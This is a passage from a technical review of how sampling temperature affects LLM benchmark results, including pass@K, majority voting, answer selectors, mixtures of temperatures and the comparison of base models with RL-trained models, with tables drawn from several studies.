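Alimaskina and colleagues also tested how temperature affects compressed models. The table shows their results for two sizes of Qwen3 at 2 bits per weight, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The accuracies match those they report elsewhere for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| | 32B, T = 0 | 32B, T = 0.6 | 8B, T = 0 | 8B, T = 0.6 |
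|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.6% | 65.0% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Answers with loops | 28.8% | 18.0% | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| Answers that hit the length limit | 26.2% | 13.2% | 98.0% | 93.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 10,248 | 7,325 | 30,140 | 28,814 |

For the larger model, the warmer setting halved the share of answers that hit the limit and made answers 29 percent shorter on average. The fall in looping is too large to be explained by chance. The 4.4-point gain in accuracy is less certain because it amounts to 22 of 500 problems and each figure comes from a single run. The gain is also small compared with the accuracy lost to compression, since the uncompressed model scored 93.0 percent. The smaller model looped on nearly every problem at both temperatures.

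Milder compression may have little effect on the best temperature. Li and colleagues found that storing three models' weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered their scores but hardly changed which temperature was best.

### Accuracy, repeatability and unusable answers

Temperature can change the average score by changing how often the model produces an answer that the evaluator can grade, even if the model reasons no better or worse. For the compressed Qwen3-32B, if every answer that hit the length limit counted as wrong, then 82 percent of the finished answers were correct at T = 0 and 75 percent at T = 0.6. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the warmer setting damaged the reasoning. Models tend to loop on harder problems, and fewer answers looped at T = 0.6, so the extra answers that finished were probably on harder problems and more likely to be wrong. Finding out whether the reasoning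 also got worse would require comparing the two settings problem by problem.

Potatmitis and colleagues found that scores varied across repeated runs about as much at T = 0 as at T = 0.7, and in some cases more, even though evaluators often choose T = 0 to get the same score every time. They tested nine combinations of task and procedure, two of which showed no variation at any temperature because they always scored zero or full marks.

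Part of the explanation may be that the computers running the model process requests from many users in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the calculated probabilities. Didenko and colleagues describe a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at T = 0 gave 80 different outputs. With software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 outputs were identical. The procedures that Potatmitis and colleagues used may also include random steps.

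The same study suggests that unusable answers can lower average scores without much changing the variation between runs. When Potatmitis and colleagues rewrote the prompts and the code that extracts final answers, average scores rose for all ten procedures they tried, but the uncertainty from run to run stayed about the same. The score for simply asking the model for an answer rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A temperature study with a fragile answer format could therefore report a large change in accuracy that better prompts would have removed, and the spread of its scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

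A perfectly repeatable score can still be imprecise. Didenko and colleagues cite Evan Miller's argument that lowering the temperature may only move the randomness from the draws to the choice of questions. For example, a model might take a 100-question true/false exam on which its chance of being right at T = 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Averaging many answers to each question at T = 1 gives an exam score with a standard error of 2.9 points. At T = 0 each question scores either 0 or 100 percent, and the standard error is 5 points however often the exam is repeated. Greedy decoding can also shift the average score, because it turns a 70 percent chance of being right into a certainty and a 30 percent chance into zero. If the model leans towards the right answers, the expected score rises, in one of Miller's cases from two thirds to three quarters.

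### What an average over questions hides

Renze and Guven's results suggest that accuracy on individual questions can change a good deal while the average stays flat. The differences between temperatures were significant on two of the ten subject sets in the larger exam, the logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and the mathematics questions from the SAT. They traced this to T = 0, where GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right every time or wrong every time. Its answers were more mixed at higher temperatures. Accuracy on individual questions therefore changed significantly, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

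Such changes can matter when an evaluator draws many answers per question, even though the average barely changes. For example, on an exam of 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, raising the temperature might lower the chance of success on each easy question from 95 to 94 percent and raise it on each hard question from 0 to 5 percent.

| Measure | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
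| Single-sample accuracy | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| Pass@100 | 90.0% | 99.9% |

A study that draws one answer per question would find no meaningful difference, or a slight loss, and would not detect the gain in pass@100. Experiments that draw many answers per question have found the same pattern in real models, with average accuracy staying flat while pass@K diverges.

Looking at the questions one by one might not uncover the gain either. A question with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 60 percent chance of showing no successes in ten attempts, the number used in Renze and Guven's exam, and an 86 percent chance of showing none in the three attempts that Li and colleagues made. On multiple-choice questions, a few correct answers out of ten could also be lucky guesses. Renze and Guven suggest that the multiple-choice format may have limited the effect of temperature, and that averaging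 may have hidden individual problems that were sensitive to it.

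## Experiments with many answers per question at one temperature

The best temperature is usually higher when an evaluator draws many answers to each question than when they draw one. Chen and colleagues reported this in 2021 for Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. They measured pass@K at several temperatures on HumanEval, their set of short programming problems. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

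Chen and colleagues repeated the temperature search with Codex-S, which had extra training on correct, self-contained functions. Its best temperatures were 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. They suggested that Codex-S needs a higher temperature than Codex because the extra training narrowed its distribution. All their samples used top-p with p = 0.95, and the best temperatures might be lower without top-p.

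In the same paper, Chen and colleagues used a single temperature, T = 0.6, for everything from pass@1 to pass@1,000 on APPS, a larger and harder set of programming problems. They noted that a lower temperature could have improved the pass@1 scores.

### Later tests on programming problems

*Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) similarly recommends T = 0 or 0.2 for pass@1 with Codex, and 0.6 to 1.0 for pass@10 and pass@100. These experiments varied the prompt as well as the temperature. The combination that did best at pass@1 scored only about 56 percent at both pass@10 and pass@100, presumably because the last 90 draws mostly repeated the first ten. The unmodified prompt reached 98.8 percent at pass@100.

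With a newer model, the best temperature can be well above 1. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval at five temperatures from 0 to 1.4, and pass@K generally rose with the temperature. Also adding varied problem-solving instructions to the prompt raised the best pass@100 by another 2.6 percent.

The pattern also appears in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in a flexible order instead of writing from left to right. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) reports HumanEval scores for LLaDA-8B-Instruct at seven temperatures. At the lowest, pass@1 and pass@5 were both 45.7 percent, as they must be if all five draws are identical. Pass@5 peaked at 59.6 percent at the fifth-lowest temperature, where pass@1 had fallen to 40.2 percent, so the two scores had different best temperatures even with only five draws. At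 the highest temperature, pass@5 fell to 13.7 percent and pass@1 to 4.3 percent.

All these scores depend on unit tests, which sometimes pass wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced stricter tests for HumanEval, which lowered pass@100 by up to 28.9 percent and ordinary pass@1 by up to 19.3 percent. If a higher temperature produces more wrong programs that pass, weak tests will make the best temperature for large K look higher than it is.

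### Sweeps across base and tuned models

Du and colleagues ran much wider sweeps. They tested 13 models with majority voting on 200 competition problems from MATH, and 13 models with pass@K on 100 programming tasks from MBPP. Each model answered every question 256 times at each temperature.

They describe the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH in most detail. For any given number of answers, accuracy rose with temperature to a single, fairly flat peak and then declined. The best temperature was low when the vote used few answers and rose as more were added. It changed only slowly beyond about 32 answers, so they used 128 for their other comparisons.

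The best temperature for majority voting probably stops changing as votes are added because extra votes don't change which answer is the most common. The best temperature for pass@K may keep changing because it depends on harder questions as K grows.

Because the curves are flat near the top, Du and colleagues report the range of temperatures where each model's accuracy is within two points of its peak. They treat the midpoint of this range as the model's best temperature. The table shows the ranges for voting on MATH, for the five model families with more than one version.

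| Model family | Base model | Tuned to follow instructions | Tuned on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3 | 0.5–0.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.5–0.7 | 0.5–1.3 | – |
| Llemma-7B | 0.3–0.7 | – | 0.7–1.5 |

For Mistral-7B, the midpoint rose from 0.5 for the base model to 0.6 after instruction tuning and to 1.0 after tuning on the task. Most of the other families fit this pattern, but instruction tuning lowered the midpoint for Llama-3.1-8B. On MBPP, the instruction-tuned version had the higher midpoint in five of six pairs, and the sixth was a tie.

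The tuned models' ranges mostly extend to higher temperatures without starting much higher. Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics can be sampled at 1.5 with little loss, but it does about as well at 0.5. Tuning therefore seems to reduce the loss from high temperatures without making them necessary. T = 0.7 lies within the range for 12 of the 13 models on MATH, and T = 0.9 for 12 of the 13 on MBPP. The edges of these ranges are rough, since two points amount to only four problems on MATH and two on MBPP.

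### Entropy as a measure of distance from the task

Du and colleagues think that the best temperature depends on how closely a model's training matches the task. They measure the "distance" between the two by the model's token-level entropy when it answers the task's questions at T = 0.5:

$$D = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|Y_i|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Y_i|} H_{ij}$$

Here k is the number of questions, Y_i is the model's answer to question i, |Y_i| is its length in tokens, and H_ij is the entropy at token j. The formula averages the entropy over the tokens in each answer, then over the questions. It uses the model's own answers, so it needs no answer key. The researchers chose a low temperature to keep the text stable.

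Across models, this distance correlated with the best temperature at −0.895 on MATH and −0.777 on MBPP. Models that were more certain of their next token did best at higher temperatures. A straight line through the points would account for about 80 percent of the variation in best temperature on MATH and 60 percent on MBPP. Du and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of 0.9 to 1.1 for models tuned on the task and 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models. The general-purpose range fits MATH better than MBPP, where the four general-purpose models had midpoints from 0.7 to 0.9.

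The correlation is useful, but it's weak evidence that similarity between training and task is the cause. Suppose extra training only multiplied all of a model's logits by 1.5. Sampling the new model at T = 1.5 would then give the same distribution as sampling the old one at T = 1. The new model's best temperature would be 1.5 times as high and its entropy at T = 0.5 would be lower, even though the training had added no information about the task. The formula measures how sharp the model's distribution is, and training on similar problems is only one way to sharpen it. This may not matter to someone who just wants to choose a temperature. TURN, Du and colleagues' method for choosing one, also relies on entropy.

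They also compared two ways of combining the same number of answers. Averaged over the 13 models on MATH, the midpoint was 0.78 for best-of-N, where one correct answer is enough, and 0.68 for voting. The difference is in the expected direction but small. Their ranges move in steps of 0.2, so the smallest possible shift in a midpoint is 0.1, about the size of the average gap. In Codex, going from one draw to 100 raised the best temperature by 0.6. The number of draws seems to matter more than the choice between voting and a perfect selector, at least once there are many draws. However, the MATH runs used top-k sampling with k = 20, which limits the damage at high temperatures and may have raised both midpoints.

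### Where voting and reward models stop improving

The best-of-N figures above assume a selector that never errs. Brown and colleagues measured how much is lost without one. They took the 10,000 answers per question that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct had given to 128 problems from MATH and 128 grade-school problems from GSM8K, and chose a final answer in three ways:

- a plain majority vote;
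- the single answer that a reward model scored highest;
- a vote in which each answer counted in proportion to its reward-model score.

All three improved until around 100 answers and then levelled off, while pass@K kept rising. The late gains in pass@K come from rare correct answers, which can't win a vote. A reward model could in principle pick them out, but this one mostly didn't, even though it ranked high on a public test of reward models for reasoning.

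Many of those rare correct answers came from valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller model's GSM8K solutions that ended in the right answer and found valid reasoning in more than 90 percent. Of 15 solutions to problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 were valid, one was not, and three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. A better selector would therefore have had valid solutions to choose from. This may not hold for weaker models. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27 percent on MATH with one draw to 57 percent with 10,000, and many of those successes were probably guesses.

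Programming tasks come with unit tests that can check each answer, so drawing more answers leads more directly to solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. But tests sometimes accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same program. The tests for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems rejected at least one supposedly correct solution.

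*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) later proved that the accuracy of weighted votes also levels off as the number of answers grows, at a limit that depends on both the reward model and the language model. This limit is higher than that of a plain vote if the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Weighted votes consistently did better than plain votes in the paper's experiments.

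Suppose the correct answer gets 35 percent of the draws with an average score of 0.6, and the leading wrong answer gets 45 percent with an average score of 0.4. The wrong answer wins a plain vote, but the correct one wins the weighted vote by 0.21 to 0.18. Temperature can affect both the shares and the scores. If a higher temperature lowered the correct answer's average score to 0.5 but left everything else unchanged, the wrong answer would win the weighted vote by 0.18 to 0.175. Brown and colleagues used the same settings for every attempt, so we can't tell from their results whether another temperature would have raised the plateau.

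### Selectors based on the model's own confidence

A language model's own confidence can be used to select an answer without the labelled examples or human judgements needed to train a reward model. Chen and colleagues found that picking the Codex-S program with the highest average log-probability per token beat a random pick by 11.6 points, averaged over sets of 1 to 100 draws. Picking by total log-probability could do slightly worse than a random pick. Every extra token lowers the total, so this method favours short programs.

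Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks at the whole distribution at each step and not just the token drawn. It measures how far that distribution is from uniform:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v}\log\left(|V|\,p_i(v)\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, |V| is the vocabulary size, and p_i(v) is the probability of token v at step i. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0 and a 90/10 split scores 0.51. The selector picks the answer with the highest average score.

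In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that such averages are noisy and ignore where in the response the uncertainty occurs. A model can assign high probability to each digit of the wrong calculation. They noticed that uncertain tokens come in bursts, and that in correct answers the bursts tend to come early, while the model is still choosing an approach.

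The selector first finds bursts of high entropy in each answer. A burst begins at a token whose entropy is in the top 1 percent for that answer and ends once two tokens in a row fall in the bottom 80 percent. The selector then averages the midpoints of the bursts, giving longer bursts more weight, and divides by the length of the answer to get the "entropy centroid", a number between 0 and 1. After discarding outliers, it returns the answer with the lowest centroid. In one example with 64 answers to the same question, the median centroid was about 0.47 for correct answers and 0.55 for wrong ones.

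Zhao and colleagues tested five models with 14 to 120 billion parameters on six benchmarks. They drew 32 answers per question for programming and 64 for everything else. The table gives the average gain over single-sample accuracy across the five models, in percentage points, calculated from their scores.

| Benchmark | Majority voting | Self-certainty | Lowest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | +10.1 | +2.7 | +11.4 |
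| Minerva Math (undergraduate problems) | +2.6 | −0.7 | +2.1 |
| Synlogic (logic puzzles) | +7.1 | +0.8 | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | – | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer-service tasks) | – | −3.2 | +6.8 |

The lowest centroid beat single-sample accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 points on average. Self-certainty gained only about 0.2 points on average and fell below single-sample accuracy in half of the combinations. On τ²-Bench, selecting by another confidence measure, tail confidence, cut the success rate of MiniMax M2.5, a larger model, from 66.1 to 32.0 percent.

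The centroid is about as good as voting where voting is possible, so it is mainly useful for tasks where answers can't be compared directly. Individual results are uncertain. For example, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and discarding outliers changed scores there by 3 to 7 points. A consistent gain across so many combinations is less likely to be luck, even though the models answered the same questions.

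Zhao and colleagues ran all of these experiments at fixed temperatures, 1.0 for the logic puzzles and 0.7 for everything else. A higher temperature might help the centroid, because an answer that goes wrong late would have late bursts and not be selected. It might also add random bursts throughout every answer and make the difference harder to detect. They didn't test either possibility.

### Varying the temperature with an imperfect selector

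Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, varied the temperature with a selector that can be wrong. Their method writes an answer in blocks. At each block it generates several candidates, completes each one a few times, and favours candidates whose completions reach the most common final answer. It therefore selects by agreement with the majority, without a trained reward model. With a single block, this form of best-of-N amounts to majority voting.

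They compared this selector with others on GSM8K, using Qwen3-8B. A single answer was right 89.4 percent of the time. They list 30 draws at T = 1.5 as the best-of-N hyperparameters for this benchmark.

| Selector for best-of-N | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 88.5% |
| Self-certainty | 90.1% |
| Low entropy | 90.3% |
| Agreement with the majority | 94.1% |
| Perfect selector | 98.1% |

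Choosing answers by agreement achieved a little over half of the possible gain, and choosing them by the confidence measures achieved almost none. Choosing by average log-probability was slightly worse than taking a single answer, although it helped a good deal with Codex-S.

The temperature test used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was similar at T = 0.1 and T = 1.5. But the grader took the first capital letter in the response as the answer, so errors later in the text could not affect the score. The result may not hold for tasks with long answers.

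Li, Zhang and colleagues chose very different temperatures for best-of-N with Qwen3-8B depending on the benchmark: 0.25 on HumanEval, 0.7 on MATH-500, and 1.5 on both GSM8K and GPQA. The HumanEval value is far below the 0.8 or 1.0 at which Codex did best on that benchmark with 100 draws. The models differ, but the selector may be part of the reason. Unit tests can identify a single correct program among many different ones, whereas a selector based on agreement needs programs that match, which are more common at low temperatures. If so, changing the selector can lower the best temperature for the same benchmark by more than half.

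None of these experiments varied the temperature while using a learned reward model to pick the answer, although best-of-N is often used that way. It remains untested whether the best temperature would then be close to the one for pass@K, as it should be if the reward model is very accurate, or closer to the one for single answers. It's also unclear whether the best temperature would keep rising with N, since it could start to fall if the reward model overrates some wrong answers.

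Existing methods could measure how best-of-N accuracy with a reward model changes with temperature. Brown and colleagues reused one set of answers for all three of their selectors, and sweeps like those of Du and colleagues produce about 51,000 MATH answers per model at each temperature. A reward model would only have to score each answer once, and researchers could then use the scores to calculate best-of-N accuracy for any N up to 256.

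## Experiments that spread samples over several temperatures

An evaluator who doesn't know the best temperature could divide the samples among several. Two studies disagree about how much this helps. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues found a large gain and concluded that sampling at one temperature explores only part of what a model can do. In November 2026, Orly and colleagues found that a single temperature, tuned to the number of samples, does almost as well as the best possible mixture. Both studies measured pass@K, so their results assume a selector that never errs.

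### Pooling twelve temperatures

Wu and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 1,024 answers to each question at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy answer. A question counts as solved in the pooled score if any of these 12,289 answers is right. The pooled score was 7.3 points higher than pass@1,024 at T = 0.6, on average over five benchmarks. The table gives the scores for the 4-billion-parameter model and the average gain for all four.

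| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen3-4B, T = 0.6 | Qwen3-4B, pooled | Extra questions solved | Average gain, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 60.0% | 73.3% | 4 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 66.7% | 76.7% | 3 | 7.5 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 134 | 95.5% | 98.5% | 4 | 3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 175 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 7 | 5.7 |
| Hi-ToM (who believes what in a story) | 200 | 83.0% | 92.0% | 18 | 10.1 |

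Qwen3-4B's average accuracy hardly changed with temperature on any of the five, much as in Renze and Guven's experiments. Wu and colleagues explain that easy questions, which the model solves at any temperature, dominate the average.

Lucky guesses could inflate a pooled score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. When a model answered an AIME question correctly in 32 or fewer of 1,024 attempts, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the reasoning with human-written solutions and discarded the answers whose reasoning it judged invalid. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain most of the AIME gains, unless GPT-5 often accepted invalid reasoning.

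### Are some questions solvable only at certain temperatures?

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to some hard questions that a model can solve at one temperature but not at another. Their main example is an AIME 2025 question about how many times sin(7π sin 5x) equals zero between 0 and 2π. At T = 0.7, Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts, both times by working out when sin 5x is a multiple of 1/7. At T = 0.9, it never solved the question and typically guessed the number from a list of approximate crossing points.

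Chance could easily produce this difference. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, the draws at T = 0.9 would include no success about 13.5 percent of the time. With 12 temperatures and dozens of questions, such a pattern has many opportunities to appear. If a model solved a question once in 1,024 attempts on average at every temperature, each set of 1,024 draws would have a 37 percent chance of containing no success, so the question would look unsolvable at four or five of the 12 temperatures.

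The pooled score has a related problem, because it uses twelve times as many draws as the score at T = 0.6 and so can be higher even when temperature makes no difference. In the same example, the model would solve the question 63 percent of the time with the draws at T = 0.6 and almost always with the pooled draws. In Orly and colleagues' data for Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, a twelvefold increase from 32 to 384 draws, all at T = 0.6, raised pass@K from 80.9 to 92.0 percent.

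Wu and colleagues answer this objection with a larger run at one temperature. They drew 13,312 answers to each AIME 2025 question from Qwen3-4B at T = 0.7, slightly more than the pooled total. After the first 1,024 draws, the model reached the right final answer to some further questions, but GPT-5 rejected the reasoning each time. Pooling the temperatures solved two more questions than this run did, so the gain with about the same number of draws was 6.7 points rather than 13.3. Presumably T = 0.7 had already solved two of the questions that T = 0.6 missed.

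The strength of the evidence from those two questions depends on how many correct answers the model gave to each. If temperature made no difference, each correct answer would have had a 46 percent chance of coming from the other temperatures rather than from the long run at T = 0.7. Luck would then produce this result about 21 percent of the time with one correct answer per question, and less than 1 percent of the time with three per question. The long run makes it less likely that repetition explains the whole gain, but only for one model on 30 questions.

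Another of their results suggests that including high temperatures matters more than covering a wide range. They needed fewer temperatures to reach the full pooled score when they added them from the highest down than from the lowest up. They concluded that high temperatures can also produce the solutions found at low ones.

### Temperature profiles

Orly and colleagues measured success rates more closely, testing Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, some as high as 4.2, and about 10,000 for the harder programming questions. They call the curve of success rate against temperature the question's temperature profile.

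Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so each profile started at either 100 percent or zero. Profiles that started at 100 percent fell steadily as the temperature rose, while those that started at zero climbed to a single peak and then fell. On many easy questions the peak was very close to T = 0, which means the greedy answer was wrong but a little randomness was enough to fix it.

Orly and colleagues fitted their measurements with smooth curves that can have only one peak, so the fits could not have revealed a second. The evidence for a single peak comes from the raw measurements, which rarely departed from a single-peaked shape by more than sampling error would explain.

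The exact formula for a question's hardness, the number of draws needed for a 63 percent chance of success, is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Here p is the chance of success on one draw at the question's best temperature. A question with p = 50 percent has a hardness of 1.4, and one with p = 1 percent has a hardness of 99.5.

A question's efficient range contains every temperature at which its success rate is at least half its highest value. The range narrows slowly as questions get harder. On MATH-500, a tenfold increase in hardness narrowed it by about 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and by only 0.05 for Mistral.

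Orly and colleagues then grouped questions of similar hardness and looked for the temperature that fell within the efficient range of the most questions in each group. On Hi-ToM, that temperature covered at least 83 percent of the questions in every group. On MATH-500, it covered all of the easiest questions but only 33 to 67 percent of those in one of the two hardest groups, depending on the model. So Wu and colleagues are right that hard questions differ in their best temperature, but one temperature can still suit many of them reasonably well.

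### When a mixture beats a single temperature

To find out how much a mixture could gain, Orly and colleagues worked out the best one for each model and benchmark. Let p_ij be the success rate on question i at temperature j, and K_j the number of draws at that temperature. The average chance that every draw fails is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j}(1-p_{ij})^{K_j}$$

and the best mixture is the set of K_j that makes this smallest while adding up to K. If the K_j can be fractions, the problem is convex, which means that it has no false minimum where a search could get stuck. A standard solver can therefore find the best fractions, and a short search finds good whole numbers nearby. The calculation needs labelled data, because it starts from the success rates.

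In an invented example, a model draws 50 samples for each of two questions. Its success rate on question A is 4 percent at T = 0.4 and 1 percent at T = 1.2. On question B, these rates are reversed. At T = 0.8, its success rate is 3 percent on both questions.

| How to use 50 draws | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at T = 0.4 | 87.0% | 39.5% | 63.3% |
| 25 at T = 0.4 and 25 at T = 1.2 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
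| All at T = 0.8 | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

Splitting the draws beats using only one question's best temperature, but drawing every sample at the compromise temperature, T = 0.8, beats both. Splitting would beat the compromise only if the success rate at T = 0.8 were below about 2.5 percent, the average of 4 and 1 percent. If each question were unsolvable at the other's best temperature, the threshold would be half the peak rate, which is why Orly and colleagues use one half to define the efficient range. They call this the short-sampling effect.

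They also argue that using too many temperatures hurts much more than using too few, but this doesn't seem to follow from their formula. If the 1 percent in the example were zero, splitting would solve 64 percent, and a single compromise temperature could solve anything from zero to 87 percent, depending on its success rate. Splitting needlessly would therefore lower the solve rate by at most 23 points, while failing to split could lower it by 64. If single temperatures do well in practice, it is because real profiles overlap.

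The second reason that mixtures gain little is that the best temperature depends mostly on questions with a hardness near K. With K = 100, an extra draw adds the most on a question with a hardness of 100, and at least 37 percent as much on questions with a hardness between about 32 and 625. A single temperature therefore only has to suit questions of similar hardness, which have more in common than the questions in the benchmark as a whole. Orly and colleagues call this the Goldilocks effect, and they call both reasons "dulling effects" because they reduce the advantage of a mixture.

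The measured gains are small. The table gives pass@K for Mistral on LiveCodeBench, with the best single temperature at each K in brackets. The even spread divides the samples equally among 16 temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0.

| K | T = 0.3 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.9 | Best single temperature | Best mixture | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 17.7% | 15.4% | 18.6% (0.3) | 18.6% | 16.6% |
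| 16 | 38.0% | 45.7% | 47.4% | 47.5% (0.8) | 47.5% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 55.3% | 70.1% | 74.4% | 74.4% (0.9) | 74.4% | 67.8% |
| 512 | 66.0% | 83.3% | 89.0% | 89.1% (1.0) | 89.1% | 83.3% |

For any single temperature used at every K, there is some K where the best mixture beats it by about 10 percent. The advantage nearly disappears when the single temperature is chosen separately for each K. For all four models on LiveCodeBench, the best mixture beat the best single temperature by at most half a point at any K up to 512. This comparison favours the mixture, because Orly and colleagues chose and scored both on the same questions, and a mixture has more settings to adjust.

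The best temperature doesn't always rise with K. On LiveCodeBench it rose from 0.3 to 1.0 for Mistral, but it stayed at 0.7 for Qwen3-0.6B and between 0.8 and 0.9 for GPT-OSS 20B.

These results don't fully answer Wu and colleagues' claim, because Orly and colleagues left out every question with a peak success rate below 0.1 percent. They considered such questions too rarely solved to give reliable profiles, and irrelevant at the budgets they studied, which went up to 1,024 draws. But their own formula implies that questions with a hardness up to about 6,400 still matter at 1,024 draws, and the cutoff removes everything above about 1,000. A question with a hardness of 2,000 has a 40 percent chance of being solved in 1,024 draws. Wu and colleagues' claim is about questions that a model solves once or twice in 1,024 attempts, which are close to that cutoff.

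Mixing temperatures therefore seems to add little with up to a few hundred draws, but its value for the rarest successes is uncertain. The 7.3-point gain probably comes from a combination of twelve times as many draws, a baseline temperature that was too low for some benchmarks, and some real differences between questions.

### Base models against reinforcement-learned ones

The choice of temperature also affects a debate about what reinforcement learning adds to a model. In the usual method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better with few draws, but the base models overtook them with many. On 821 competition problems, training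 raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 10.2 to 28.3 percent but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it to solve new problems.

They sampled both models at T = 0.6 with top-p of 0.95. This could put the trained model at a disadvantage when K is large, because training usually lowers a model's entropy, which makes its answers more alike. To check, they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at T = 0.6, which took T = 0.9 on one set of competition problems. The trained model's pass@K improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap. Matching entropy may not give each model its best temperature, so a fairer comparison would tune each model's temperature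 separately at each K.

The other difficulty is that a model can guess the correct answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was correct too. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each answer's reasoning several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, and it had none on a set that included many physics problems.

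Yue and colleagues had checked for guessing by hand, on a much smaller scale. Among grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These checks don't suggest that the base model guesses much more often than the trained one. Wen and colleagues, however, report that their base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The two groups used different models, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judge makes mistakes, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

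Wu and colleagues agree with Wen and colleagues that extra draws alone don't close the gap between a model and a version of it with further reinforcement learning, but argue that sampling at several temperatures does. They compared Qwen3-4B with its further-trained version, Polaris-4B-Preview, on AIME 2025. Polaris stayed ahead when both models drew up to 128 answers at one temperature. When Wu and colleagues pooled Qwen3-4B's answers from T = 0 to 1.4, each model left three questions unsolved, and two of these were the same for both. However, this seems to compare about 1,800 answers per question from Qwen3-4B with 128 from Polaris, which might also have solved more questions with as many draws.

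### Hedging or borrowing a temperature without labels

Spreading draws evenly over several temperatures needs no labelled data, and the best single temperature's advantage over it shrinks as the number of draws grows. On LiveCodeBench, the best single temperature solved 10 to 117 percent more questions than the even spread when each used one draw, depending on the model, but only 2 to 15 percent more when each used 256. On MATH-500, it solved at most 4 percent more with 256 draws. With hundreds of draws, even a small share at a good temperature is enough to solve most of the questions that the model can solve.

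An evaluator without labels must choose between this spread, a default temperature and a temperature tuned on another benchmark that has labels. Orly and colleagues' tables let readers compare all three. The next table shows pass@256 on LiveCodeBench and gives in brackets the temperatures that were best at K = 256 on the other two benchmarks.

| Model | Default, T = 0.6 | Even spread | Tuned on MATH-500 | Tuned on Hi-ToM | Tuned on LiveCodeBench |
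|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 93.5% | 92.5% | 94.2% (1.0) | 77.6% (1.5) | 94.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 77.1% | 75.9% | 79.7% (0.7) | below 38.1% (1.8) | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.4% | 90.4% | 93.3% (1.0) | 66.5% (3.0) | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.7% | 66.5% | 73.3% (0.9) | 17.4% (1.5) | 76.3% |

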